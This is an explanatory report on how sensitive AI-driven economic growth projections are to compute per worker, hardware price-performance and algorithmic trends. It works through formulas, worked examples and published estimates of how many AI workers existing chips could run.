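# How sensitive AI growth projections are to compute per worker and hardware trends

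## How computing power becomes labour in a growth model

Economic growth models calculate how an economy's output changes over time based on its workers, equipment, buildings and technology. A few of these models include artificial intelligence (AI) as labour that money can buy. To get the number of AI workers, the modeller divides the computing power available for running AI by the computing power AI needs to do one person's work. The model then adds the AI workers to the human workforce and calculates output over time.

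The economist Robin Hanson put machine intelligence into a standard growth model in 2001. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that growth in Hanson's model rose from 4.3% a year to around 40% once machines did most jobs. Computing capacity was improving at roughly 40% a year, so the hardware trend determined the result. Later models are more elaborate, but they still depend on a few numbers about computing, some of them uncertain by several factors of ten.

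### From dollars to AI workers

The process of turning computing power into labour starts with spending on chips. The amount of computation a chip performs is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and its speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a growth model from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its benchmark. An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Newer chips have since overtaken it, but it still works as an example.

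Hardware price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys. Forecasters usually state its improvement as a doubling time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) put the doubling time for AI chips at about two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms also improve, so the same result takes fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022.

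Modellers combine hardware and algorithms into one quantity called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. In an example from Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. A better algorithm raises the effective compute of every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only those who buy the new chips.

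In the last step, *GATE* divides the effective compute assigned to a task by the compute per worker for that task to get the number of "digital workers" doing it. Compute per worker, also called the runtime requirement, is the computation per unit of time needed to run one AI worker. An AI worker is an accounting unit, defined as the amount of running AI that does the work of one human at a given task, and need not be a single program.

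If compute per worker is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one H100 does the work of one worker, and the hardware costs $30,000. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the hardware for one worker costs $300,000, and at 10¹³ FLOP/s it costs $300. These prices are calculated here from *GATE*'s chip figures and exclude electricity, buildings and networking. Published estimates of compute per worker span a range at least this wide. In *GATE*, each extra unit of computing also costs more the faster the world tries to build it.

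### Training once, running many copies

Developers must train an AI model before anyone can run it, which means adjusting its internal numbers over a huge quantity of data. Training is a fixed cost. The finished model is a file that its owner can copy at almost no expense, but each running copy occupies chips for as long as it works. In an essay on this "train-once-deploy-many" property, Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs a few dozen.

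The model has two separate compute requirements. The training requirement, an amount in FLOP, determines which tasks AI can do. Compute per worker, a rate in FLOP/s, determines how many AI workers the available chips can support.

Davidson's central guesses put the training requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks at 10³⁶ FLOP and compute per worker at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, both with 2020 algorithms. A training run of that size spread over 10⁷ seconds, about four months, would use 10²⁹ FLOP/s, and the same chips could then run 10¹³ AI workers. This report's rough calculation matches Davidson's own figure of about ten trillion. If each worker needed a thousand times as much compute, the chips could still run ten billion, more than the number of people alive. Even a large error in compute per worker may therefore hardly matter in a model where training is the hard part, but a thousandfold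 error changes the price of labour a thousandfold in a model that starts from AI already able to do the work.

Developers can also trade training compute against running compute, within limits. A model that "thinks" longer, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can match a model trained with more compute. *GATE* puts the exchange rate at one to two orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) of extra running compute for each OOM of training compute saved, up to a few OOMs in all. According to an Epoch AI essay, if one OOM of training compute is worth about one OOM of running compute, an economy that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies of a model that is also twice as productive per chip, so output quadruples. The essay expects this to hold only for some number of doublings, because every product requires some minimum amount of computation.

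### Labour that investment can accumulate

A production function is a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Erdil and Besiroglu use one of the simplest:

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

Y is output per year, L the number of workers (human and AI), K the stock of capital such as machines and buildings, and A the level of technology. The exponent α, set at 0.7, determines how strongly output responds to labour. Doubling both L and K doubles output, while doubling K alone raises it by only 23%.

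In an ordinary economy, investment adds to K but not to L, because it doesn't produce more workers. Each round of investment spreads more equipment over the same workforce and achieves less than the round before. With these exponents, ten times the capital only doubles output. With AI workers, part of each year's investment buys capital and part buys labour, at a price set by chips and compute per worker. Ten times as much of both gives ten times the output, and ten times as much to reinvest. Growth therefore need not fade, and its pace depends on how much labour a dollar buys. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe artificial labour as "labour-like in production but capital-like in accumulation".

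Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a simple example. It assumes that software is as economically useful per FLOP as the human brain, that there is no new technology, and that chip prices do not fall. Under these assumptions, reinvesting around 45% of output in computing hardware pushes growth above 30% a year, a pace this literature calls explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output exceeding 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a crash does not count.

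Research strengthens the effect because more workers also produce more ideas. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so doubling the inputs can more than double output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. Erdil and Besiroglu find that this still happens under realistic estimates of how much harder it gets to come up with new ideas.

### Levels, trends and structure

In these models, compute per worker and the training requirement are levels, which set how much computation a given result takes. Trends are the rates at which better hardware, better algorithms and higher spending make more computation available. Davidson multiplies these three factors together to get the effective compute in the largest training run, so their growth rates add. A hardware slowdown therefore removes a smaller share of total growth when spending and algorithms supply most of it, and a large share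 when they have stalled.

The structure of the simple production function above, meaning the form of its equation, rests on a generous assumption about AI, because L counts an AI worker as a replacement for any human worker at any task. *GATE* and Davidson's model instead divide work into many tasks, some of which AI can do. A substitution parameter, rho, sets how far plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others, and a more negative rho means stronger bottlenecks.

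If AI takes over half of all tasks, humans move to the other half, doubling the number of people per task, and output at least doubles in Davidson's simplified version. Adding more AI workers raises output further, but with rho at −0.5, Davidson's best guess, the total gain can never exceed eightfold. The same formula, applied here to other values, gives a ceiling of fourfold at rho = −1 and thirty-twofold at −0.25. Near the ceiling, cutting compute per worker by another factor of ten adds almost nothing to output.

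Physical bottlenecks work in a similar way. Davidson supposes that output would rise about sixfold if AI did all cognitive work but the economy had no additional machines or buildings, though he calls this number a wild guess. *GATE* can include land and natural resources as an input that investment cannot expand, and it caps total computing based on how much heat the planet can shed.

### The date, the growth rate and the level of output

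Sensitivity can only be assessed for a specific projection, such as the date of automation (the year in which AI can perform some share of tasks, often all of them), the growth rate of output, or the level output eventually reaches. For example, output in the half-automated economy could climb to the same eightfold ceiling at an explosive average of 52% a year over five years, or at a non-explosive 7% a year over thirty (both rates are calculated here).

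The effective FLOP gap is the difference, in orders of magnitude, between the training requirement for AI that can do all tasks and the requirement for AI that can do an early share, such as 20%. In Davidson's model, widening this gap while holding the full requirement fixed brings full automation sooner, because weaker AI starts helping with research earlier, but it also makes the transition from 20% to 100% take longer.

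### Changing one input, or all of them

Modellers test these dependencies in two main ways. In one-at-a-time analysis, they move one input to its low and high values while holding the others at their best guesses, then repeat this for each input. The advantage is that any change in the result must come from the input that moved. In Monte Carlo analysis, they draw all the inputs at random from their ranges, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times to get a spread of results.

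Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish how uncertain a prediction is from which inputs cause that uncertainty, two questions that economists in particular tend to merge. A Monte Carlo run alone shows only how uncertain the prediction is. Finding which inputs are responsible takes a further step, such as calculating how much the spread would shrink if one input were known exactly. The review *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) accordingly does not count a Monte Carlo run alone as a full sensitivity analysis, though it rates one-at-a-time results higher when a Monte Carlo run accompanies them.

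Varying one input at a time works for the first half of the chain, because dollars, price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and compute per worker only multiply or divide. A tenfold cut in compute per worker gives ten times as many AI workers, whatever the chips cost. The method becomes unreliable where the result depends on the scarcest of several inputs, because the effect of changing one then depends on the levels of the others.

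*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research rather than the whole economy. In the model, AI progress can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers only if two measures of returns, one for efficiency and one for capability, both exceed one. With best-guess inputs, they are 1.07 and 3.45. The capability figure depends partly on how research work is spread between short and long tasks, and on how easily one task can be substituted for another. Setting either input to its pessimistic end leaves capability returns near 1.4, so progress could still accelerate. Setting both there lowers capability returns to about 0.54, so it could not. (These variations are calculated here from Tadepalli's formula and ranges.) A table that varied one input at a time would show both as irrelevant to the outcome.

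Using 200,000 random draws, Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about efficiency progress alone explains 45% of the variation in the outcome, and uncertainty about the other five inputs together explains 24%. That leaves 31% for interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs, which tests that vary one input at a time cannot detect.

Varying one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues represent these combinations as a cube with the best guess at its centre. Moving one input at a time stays within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, so it never tests the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. That sphere fills about half the cube with three inputs, but only a quarter of one percent with ten. The practical loss is smaller than these percentages suggest if many corners are implausible,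 which is a reason to model how inputs move together. Davidson did this in 10,000 runs, for instance by making low training requirements tend to go with fast investment growth, and redrew combinations that implied AI had already automated more than 1% of the economy. The median time from 20% to 100% automation was three years, compared with five when every input was at its best guess.

Monte Carlo results still depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. An input with a wide range will look important, and Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may adjust ranges until the spread of results looks presentable. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's draws, but Tadepalli does not treat that share as the probability of continued acceleration, because it reflects input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

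## A minimal model worked in numbers

A tenfold error in compute per worker can move a projected automation date by eighteen months or eight years, depending on how fast computing power grows. A one-equation model shows why. The dates, totals and shares below are this report's own calculations, using published inputs where a source is named.

Let C be the effective compute available for running AI, in FLOP/s, and c the compute per worker. The number of AI workers is N = C/c. Suppose that C grows at a constant rate g from its present level C0, so that C = C0 × e^(g×t) after t years. Setting N equal to some target N* and solving for t gives the date at which the AI workforce reaches the target:

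t* = ln(N* × c / C0) / g

The product N* × c is the effective compute that the target workforce needs, so the logarithm is the distance, D, that computing power still has to grow, and g is the speed at which it is growing. Davidson also estimates the length of the transition to full automation by dividing distance by speed.

Suppose today's chips can run 10,000 AI workers and the target is a billion. Effective compute must grow by a factor of 100,000, which is five orders of magnitude or 16.6 doublings. If it doubles every nine months, the target is 12.5 years away.

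C0 and c must refer to the same algorithms. Davidson's central guess of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per worker assumes 2020 algorithms. *GATE* cites studies finding that the computation needed to train a model to a given accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months. If the computation needed to run AI falls at the same pace, six years of progress cut compute per worker by a factor of between 23 and 256. Dividing today's physical FLOP/s by the 2020 figure would then put the date 4.5 to 8 doubling times too late.

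### What goes into the growth rate

The growth rates of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency add up exactly to g only if they are continuous rates, which are easy to confuse with ordinary annual rates. A quantity that multiplies by 2.5 in a year has an ordinary growth rate of 150% but a continuous rate of ln(2.5), or about 92%. A continuous rate of 150% would multiply it by about 4.5.

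Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year, which is the 92% just mentioned. Chip performance per dollar, which rises 49% a year in ordinary terms, accounts for 40 percentage points of that, and growth in spending accounts for the other 52 or so. Algorithmic progress that halves compute needs every 9 to 16 months adds another 52 to 92 points. The total is 144% to 184% a year, so 150% is a reasonable, if slightly low, round number for present conditions.

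The total also depends on what counts as computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year while the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Growing by five OOMs takes 12 years at the first rate and seven and a half at the second. The two rates can differ partly because a chip generating text often spends more time fetching a model's numbers from memory than multiplying them, so faster memory yields more text from the same FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates growth of 3.4-fold a year for compute and 4.1-fold for memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data, and predicts that the slower of the two will limit growth in the long run.

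*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, a continuous rate of 161% to 230%, not counting growth in spending. The chip and algorithm trends above add up to only 92% to 132%. Part of the difference may be economic, since the paper lists economic forces alongside better hardware and algorithms. If sellers are accepting thinner margins, for example, they can't keep doing so indefinitely. Benchmarks also cover much less than a whole job, so the cost of doing a job may fall at a different rate.

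### A tenfold error costs 3.3 doublings

Multiplying c by ten adds ln(10), about 2.3, to the distance, which delays the date by ln(10)/g. Since the doubling time is ln(2)/g, the delay is always 3.3 doubling times, whatever the target, the starting stock of chips or the original estimate of c.

| Doubling time of effective compute | Growth per year | Continuous rate g | Delay if c is ten times higher | Time to cover five OOMs |
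|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 4.5× | 150% | 1.5 years | 7.7 years |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 92% | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 2 years | 1.41× | 35% | 6.6 years | 33 years |
| 2.5 years | 1.32× | 28% | 8.3 years | 42 years |
| 3 years | 1.26× | 23% | 10 years | 50 years |

The shift depends on the logarithm of the error, so a thousandfold error causes three times the shift of a tenfold one, or 7.5 years if compute doubles every nine months and 25 years if it doubles every two and a half years. An estimate ten times too low causes a shift of the same size as one ten times too high, but in the opposite direction.

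Vagueness about the target has the same effect as uncertainty about c. According to Epoch AI's essay on the compute crunch, there are about 30 million software engineers in the world. The world's population is roughly 270 times larger. At a nine-month doubling time, a forecaster who means "enough AI workers to match every software engineer" and one who means "as many AI workers as people" will differ by about six years, even if they agree on everything about the technology.

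The formula also gives the date when the training requirement will be met, if that requirement replaces N* × c and the effective compute of today's largest training run replaces C0. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, physical training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the training requirement shifts the date by 1.4 years, or by about one year if algorithmic progress is included. Training compute can't keep growing this fast, because one training run can't use more than all the chips in the world, and the supply of new chips is growing only half as fast.

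AI can replace workers only once it has been trained and there is enough compute to run the copies needed, so automation starts at the later of those two dates. Davidson finds that compute for running AI is rarely the bottleneck. If training finishes five years after there is enough compute to run the AI, and that compute doubles every nine months, c could be a hundred times higher without delaying automation. The 3.3-doublings rule applies in full only when compute for running AI is the constraint.

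### When slower chips matter

A hardware slowdown lowers the growth rate but doesn't change how far growth eventually goes. Suppose price-performance has been doubling every two years, a continuous rate of 35% a year, and slows to doubling every three years, or 23%. The total growth rate then falls by about 12 percentage points.

If total growth was 150% a year, the hardware slowdown lengthens the time to cover five OOMs from 7.7 years to 8.3, a delay of about 0.6 years. If hardware was the only source of growth, the time rises from 33 years to 50, a delay of about 17. The second delay is 26 times as long because the same slowdown removes a third of the growth rate instead of 8%, and because the original wait was already more than four times as long. For small slowdowns, the delay is roughly D × Δg/g², where Δg is the growth lost, so halving total growth quadruples the delay from a given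 slowdown.

This can reverse which of the two inputs matters more. At 150% growth, a tenfold error in compute per worker moves the date by 1.5 years, more than twice the delay from slower chips. With hardware alone, the same error moves the date by 6.6 years, while slower chips delay it by 17. A sensitivity table that reports only one of these cases will mislead readers about the other.

Spending is still growing fast. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, up 110% in a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at the AI developer Anthropic and threefold at its competitor OpenAI. But if Nvidia's data centre revenue kept growing at 110% a year, it would equal a world economy of $100 trillion in a little over seven years, so spending growth must slow well before then.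 The hardware-only case describes a later period, when spending has levelled off, better than it describes the next few years, though it also requires algorithmic progress to stop.

### Distance against speed

In practice both D and g are uncertain. If the uncertainties are modest and independent of each other, the variance of the date, which is the square of its standard deviation, is approximately:

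Var(t*) ≈ Var(D)/g² + D² × Var(g)/g⁴

The first term comes from the distance and the second from the speed. To derive them, note that a small change in D moves the date by 1/g times as much, while a small change in g moves it by −D/g² times as much. Squaring these two multipliers and applying them to the variances of D and g gives the formula. Dividing both sides by (t*)², which equals D²/g², leaves a simpler rule:

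(relative uncertainty of the date)² ≈ (relative uncertainty of the distance)² + (relative uncertainty of the speed)²

If the distance has a larger relative uncertainty (standard deviation divided by central estimate) than the speed, it contributes more of the variance.

If the distance is five OOMs with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs, and growth is 150% a year with a standard deviation of 30 points, the relative uncertainties are 30% and 20%. The central date is 7.7 years away. Uncertainty about the distance alone would give that date a standard deviation of 2.3 years, uncertainty about growth alone 1.5 years, and the two together 2.8 years. The distance accounts for 69% of the variance.

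The 30-point figure for speed is roughly what disagreement over the rate of algorithmic progress would produce. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* puts this progress in language models at the equivalent of doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months, and *GATE* uses 9 to 16 months. Together, these estimates range from 52% to 166% a year. Treating that range as two standard deviations on either side of the middle gives a standard deviation of 29 points. The 1.5 OOMs for distance is an illustrative choice, and a modest one, since some forecasters think this input is uncertain by several OOMs.

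If the target is ten OOMs away and the standard deviation is still 1.5 OOMs, the relative uncertainty of the distance falls to 15%, and its share of the variance to 36%. The effect of an error in the growth rate grows with the distance, while an error in c changes the distance by a fixed amount. Compute per worker therefore matters more than the trend for close targets and less for distant ones. Two forecasters who agree about c and g can rank their importance differently if one is asking about ten million AI workers and the other about ten trillion.

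If hardware alone drives progress, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth of chip performance per dollar, 36% to 66% a year, implies a relative uncertainty of about 15% in the speed. Over five OOMs, uncertainty about the distance would then matter more than uncertainty about the speed once the distance's standard deviation exceeded about three quarters of an OOM. The interval reflects only the error in estimating the past trend from twelve quarters of sales. Price-performance was nearly flat in those quarters until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year, so uncertainty about the next decade is surely larger.

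The approximation understates how late the date could be. Because g is in the denominator, slow growth delays the date by more than fast growth advances it. In the five-OOM example, growth two standard deviations below the central estimate delays the date by 5.1 years, while growth two standard deviations above advances it by only 2.2. The approximation gives 3.1 years for both. If g might be close to zero, the approximation is useless and only simulation will work.

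It also assumes that D and g are independent. If AI that is easier to build also attracts investment faster, as in Davidson's Monte Carlo runs, a short distance comes with a high speed, and both make the date earlier. A correlation of −0.5 between distance and speed raises the standard deviation in the example from 2.8 years to 3.3.

### The ceiling on output

So far the target has been a number of workers. Calculating their output introduces rho, the substitution parameter, and the ceiling that bottlenecks put on output.

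Suppose output Y depends on the amount of work y done on each of many equally important tasks:

Y = (average of y^rho across tasks)^(1/rho)

We measure work so that y = 1 on every task when humans do everything, which makes Y = 1 as well. If AI then does a share f of the tasks in unlimited quantity, y on those tasks goes to infinity and, because rho is negative, y^rho goes to zero. Those tasks add nothing to the average, which leaves only the human tasks, a share 1 − f of the total.

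What happens next depends on the people who used to do the automated tasks. *GATE* allows for two extremes. Either the displaced workers leave the workforce for good, or they all move smoothly to the tasks that remain. If they leave, y stays at 1 on the human tasks, and output can rise at most by a factor of

(1 − f)^(1/rho)

If they move, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people, and the ceiling rises by that same factor, to

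(1 − f)^(1/rho − 1)

With half of tasks automated and rho at −0.5, the two ceilings are 4 and 8, and the second is Davidson's. With three quarters automated, they are 16 and 64, so whether displaced workers find new tasks matters more as automation spreads.

A finite AI workforce raises output less than an unlimited one would. The table shows output as a multiple of what humans alone would produce, assuming that AI does half of all tasks, rho is −0.5, and AI workers are spread evenly over the automated tasks.

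| AI workers per human worker (before automation) | Output if displaced workers leave | Output if displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 8 |

Moving down one row has the same effect as cutting compute per worker tenfold with the stock of chips unchanged. If displaced workers move, the first such cut more than doubles output, the second adds 43%, the third 14% and the fourth 4%. An economist who expects ten AI workers per person therefore needs a good estimate of c, but one who expects a thousand can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction and still estimate output to within about 12%.

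Raising the share of tasks that AI can do has a much larger effect near the ceiling. Going from 50% to 60% lifts the ceiling from 8 to almost 16. That share depends on the training requirement, which is another reason the importance of compute per worker changes as the AI workforce grows.

The date formula still applies below the ceiling. Output reaches 6.6 times its old level when there are a hundred AI workers per person, and a tenfold error in c moves that date by 3.3 doublings. But output cannot exceed eight times its old level, however many AI workers there are, until AI takes over more tasks.

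### Growth that changes along the way

Actual growth in computing power is uneven. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Physical compute would take 6.4 years to grow by five OOMs at the 2023 rate and 12.6 years at the later rate. A forecast that extrapolated the 2023 rate would therefore have been off by about six years, which is more than the effect of a hundredfold error in c at the later rate.

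When g varies, the target date is when accumulated growth reaches D. A small error in c shifts that date in proportion to 1/g, where g is the growth rate on that date, not the average over the whole period. Suppose growth runs at 150% for five years and then drops to 50%. Five OOMs now take 13 years, and a tenfold increase in c adds 4.6 years, three times as much as it would without the slowdown.

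Feedback from AI to research works in the opposite direction. If AI workers help design chips and algorithms, g rises as the target approaches. In Davidson's simulations, this feedback shortens the passage from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5. If it had doubled growth from 150% to 300% by the time the target was near, a tenfold error in c would move the date by only about nine months. The minimal model leaves out both this feedback and the possibility that cheaper AI workers speed up growth in the whole economy, which then funds more chips. Erdil and Besiroglu include the second effect in their model of labour that can be bought, where compute per worker changes the growth rate itself.

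The other large omission is the price of chips. The formula assumes that price-performance keeps improving on trend however much computing power the world tries to buy. *GATE* lets costs rise because factories and suppliers can't expand at once, and the 2026 market gives this some support. Epoch AI's essay estimated in May that demand for AI output, at an unchanged price and model size, was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it was growing 3.4-fold, though it called these estimates highly uncertain. By November, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress was telling investors that rents for the company's B300 chip had risen more than 60% since its launch, and that customers were renewing leases on the much older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price (王 and 谭, 2026, *直击英伟达财报电话会*). At the measured rate of improvement in chip performance per dollar, a 60% rise in rents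 cancels about 14 months of progress for renters.

The squeeze may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply within a few weeks. Kress also said that the price of AI output had fallen by nearly 60% since May, even as chip rents rose, so the two can move in opposite directions, at least for a time.

Higher prices also distort the calculation of g. If spending on chips rises by 110% in a year while the price of a given chip rises by 20%, the computing power bought rises by only 75%, before any improvement in chip design. A forecaster who adds the growth in dollars to a price-performance trend measured when prices were stable will overstate the growth of C and predict too early a date.

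## Counting the AI workers that existing chips could run

The minimal model began with chips that could run 10,000 AI workers, a number chosen for convenience. Estimates for real chips are far higher and disagree widely. In 2025 Epoch AI put the number of "digital workers" that OpenAI alone could deploy at about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom. If effective compute doubles every nine months, a forecaster who starts from the bottom will expect any given AI workforce seven years later than one who starts from the top. (This figure, the comparisons between estimates below and the conversions into FLOP/s are new calculations from the published numbers.)

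### OpenAI's seven million

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Epoch AI divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

Epoch AI estimated the supply of tokens in two ways. One started from OpenAI's chips, which were equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. OpenAI used some 480,000 of these to run models and kept the rest for training and experiments. Epoch AI assumed that the chips running models reached 5% to 30% of their top speed, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

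The other estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for software developers who pay for direct access brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so 19 trillion is at least the right order of magnitude.

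To estimate a human worker's output in tokens, Epoch AI used the speed of thought, about 380 words a minute, because people think far more than they say or write. Over eight hours, that comes to roughly 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

The assumption behind the thinking-speed estimate may be wrong, so Epoch AI also used data from METR, an organisation that times people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the headcount to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's final median of 7 million is near the middle of that narrower range on a logarithmic scale. The thinking-speed estimate seems mainly to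 have raised the upper end of its final interval.

Seven million AI workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but a tiny fraction of the global workforce. Epoch AI concludes that this would be too few to drive explosive growth, even if AI could fully substitute for people. AI research is a much smaller field, though. The leading developers together employ something like 10,000 people, so a few million capable AI researchers would far outnumber them.

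### Half a chip per expert

Milkweed's undated essay *Compute as People* reached a similar total from prices. In METR's study, about $80 of model use did the work of 13 hours of expert labour, or roughly $6 an hour. Renting an H100 on Amazon's cloud cost twice as much per hour, so one H100 does the work of two experts on tasks that models can already complete. Nvidia's installed chips came to about 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, and Milkweed treated these as the world's supply. Even if AI could do every white-collar job, those chips could do the work of only 8 million people, about 1% of the roughly one billion human knowledge workers.

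Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers and Milkweed's of 8 million are close only by coincidence. Epoch AI's workers run on 480,000 chips, about 15 per chip, while Milkweed's run on 4 million, two per chip. Much of this sevenfold gap comes from how the two estimates count working hours. Epoch AI compares a chip's output over 24 hours with a person's output over an eight-hour day, whereas Milkweed compares an hour of chip time with an hour of human time. Counting Milkweed's chips over the full day triples its estimate to 24 million workers and shrinks the gap per chip to a factor of about 2.4. The per-chip figures are then close, but both estimates rely on METR's tasks and so could share the same errors.

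Milkweed's conversion is also sensitive to the choice of task. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, an eight-hour run cost about $123, or roughly $15 an hour, while the testers paid a human expert about $1,855. At $15 an hour, the world's chips could support only 3 million AI workers instead of 8 million.

Milkweed also forecast that, if running costs kept falling at least tenfold a year, there would be enough compute for 10% of knowledge workers in 2026 and all of them in 2027. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) provides a way to check this. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits chip production, to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers will make from 2025 through 2027. It then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run, counting one continuously running session as one agent. With today's best models,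 agents on those chips could work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent runs nonstop and works about 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so this is 33 to 170 million agents. Milkweed counts each running agent as one worker, which makes them equal to only 3% to 17% of the knowledge workforce. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, more than the number of knowledge workers. Milkweed's 2027 forecast therefore holds with the cheaper model but not with the best ones.

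The chips may also be able to run more AI workers than are actually put to work. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either demand will grow faster than that, prices will fall, or many of the possible AI workers will go unused.

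### The brain as a yardstick

Before AI could do much paid work, forecasters used the human brain, the only system that could, to guess how much compute an AI worker would need. The standard reference is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts.

Carlsmith compared four methods. The one he trusted most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do, and it suggests 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another starts with the computation artificial systems use to imitate part of the brain, such as part of the visual system, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence that his range was not much too low. A third uses the brain's energy budget and a physical limit on the efficiency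 of computation to set an upper bound. He discussed the last method, based on how much information moves around the brain, only briefly.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He was estimating how much compute would suffice, and a cleverly designed system might need far less. He also warned that a real computer needs adequate memory and communication speed, which FLOP/s doesn't measure.

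These numbers are now six years old, but modellers still use them. A common way to count AI workers is to divide a stock of computing power by the brain's. Davidson's central guess of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is well inside Carlsmith's range, though *GATE* lets the requirement vary by task. Epoch AI tried the brain-based method on OpenAI's chips and got about 100,000 workers. It describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate is 7 million, which is only 70 times larger. The 100,000 also work around the clock, so they are equivalent to 350,000 workers on eight-hour days, which narrows the gap to a factor of 20.

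The table repeats this count across Carlsmith's range, then scales it up to all AI chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the world total for January 2026, which is about 31 times OpenAI's 480,000.

| Compute per worker | Workers on OpenAI's chips, 2025 | Workers on all AI chips, January 2026 | Share of a billion knowledge workers |
|---|---|---|---|
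| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 35 million | 1.1 billion | 110% |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 350,000 | 11 million | 1.1% |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3,500 | 110,000 | 0.01% |

At the low value, existing chips could run more AI workers than there are human knowledge workers. At the central value, AI labour is negligible beside human knowledge work, and at the high value it would be hard to find in economic statistics. At 10²¹ FLOP/s per worker, all the chips in the world could run eleven workers. The last two columns assume that nobody uses chips for training. If other companies split their chips as OpenAI did, with 44% running models, the low value still gives nearly half as many AI workers as there are human knowledge workers.

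AI performance since 2020 has ruled out part of this range for at least some work. GPT-5 uses about 1 to 5 trillion FLOP/s to generate text at the speed of human thought, and between 3 trillion and 170 trillion (roughly 10¹²·⁵ to 10¹⁴·²) to complete METR's software tasks at a human pace. On those tasks, compute per worker is clearly below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and may be below 10¹³. The brain is still the only example of a system that can do the jobs AI can't yet do. Those jobs may well need more compute, because developers have had the most success with tasks that suit their systems.

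### Why compute per worker keeps changing

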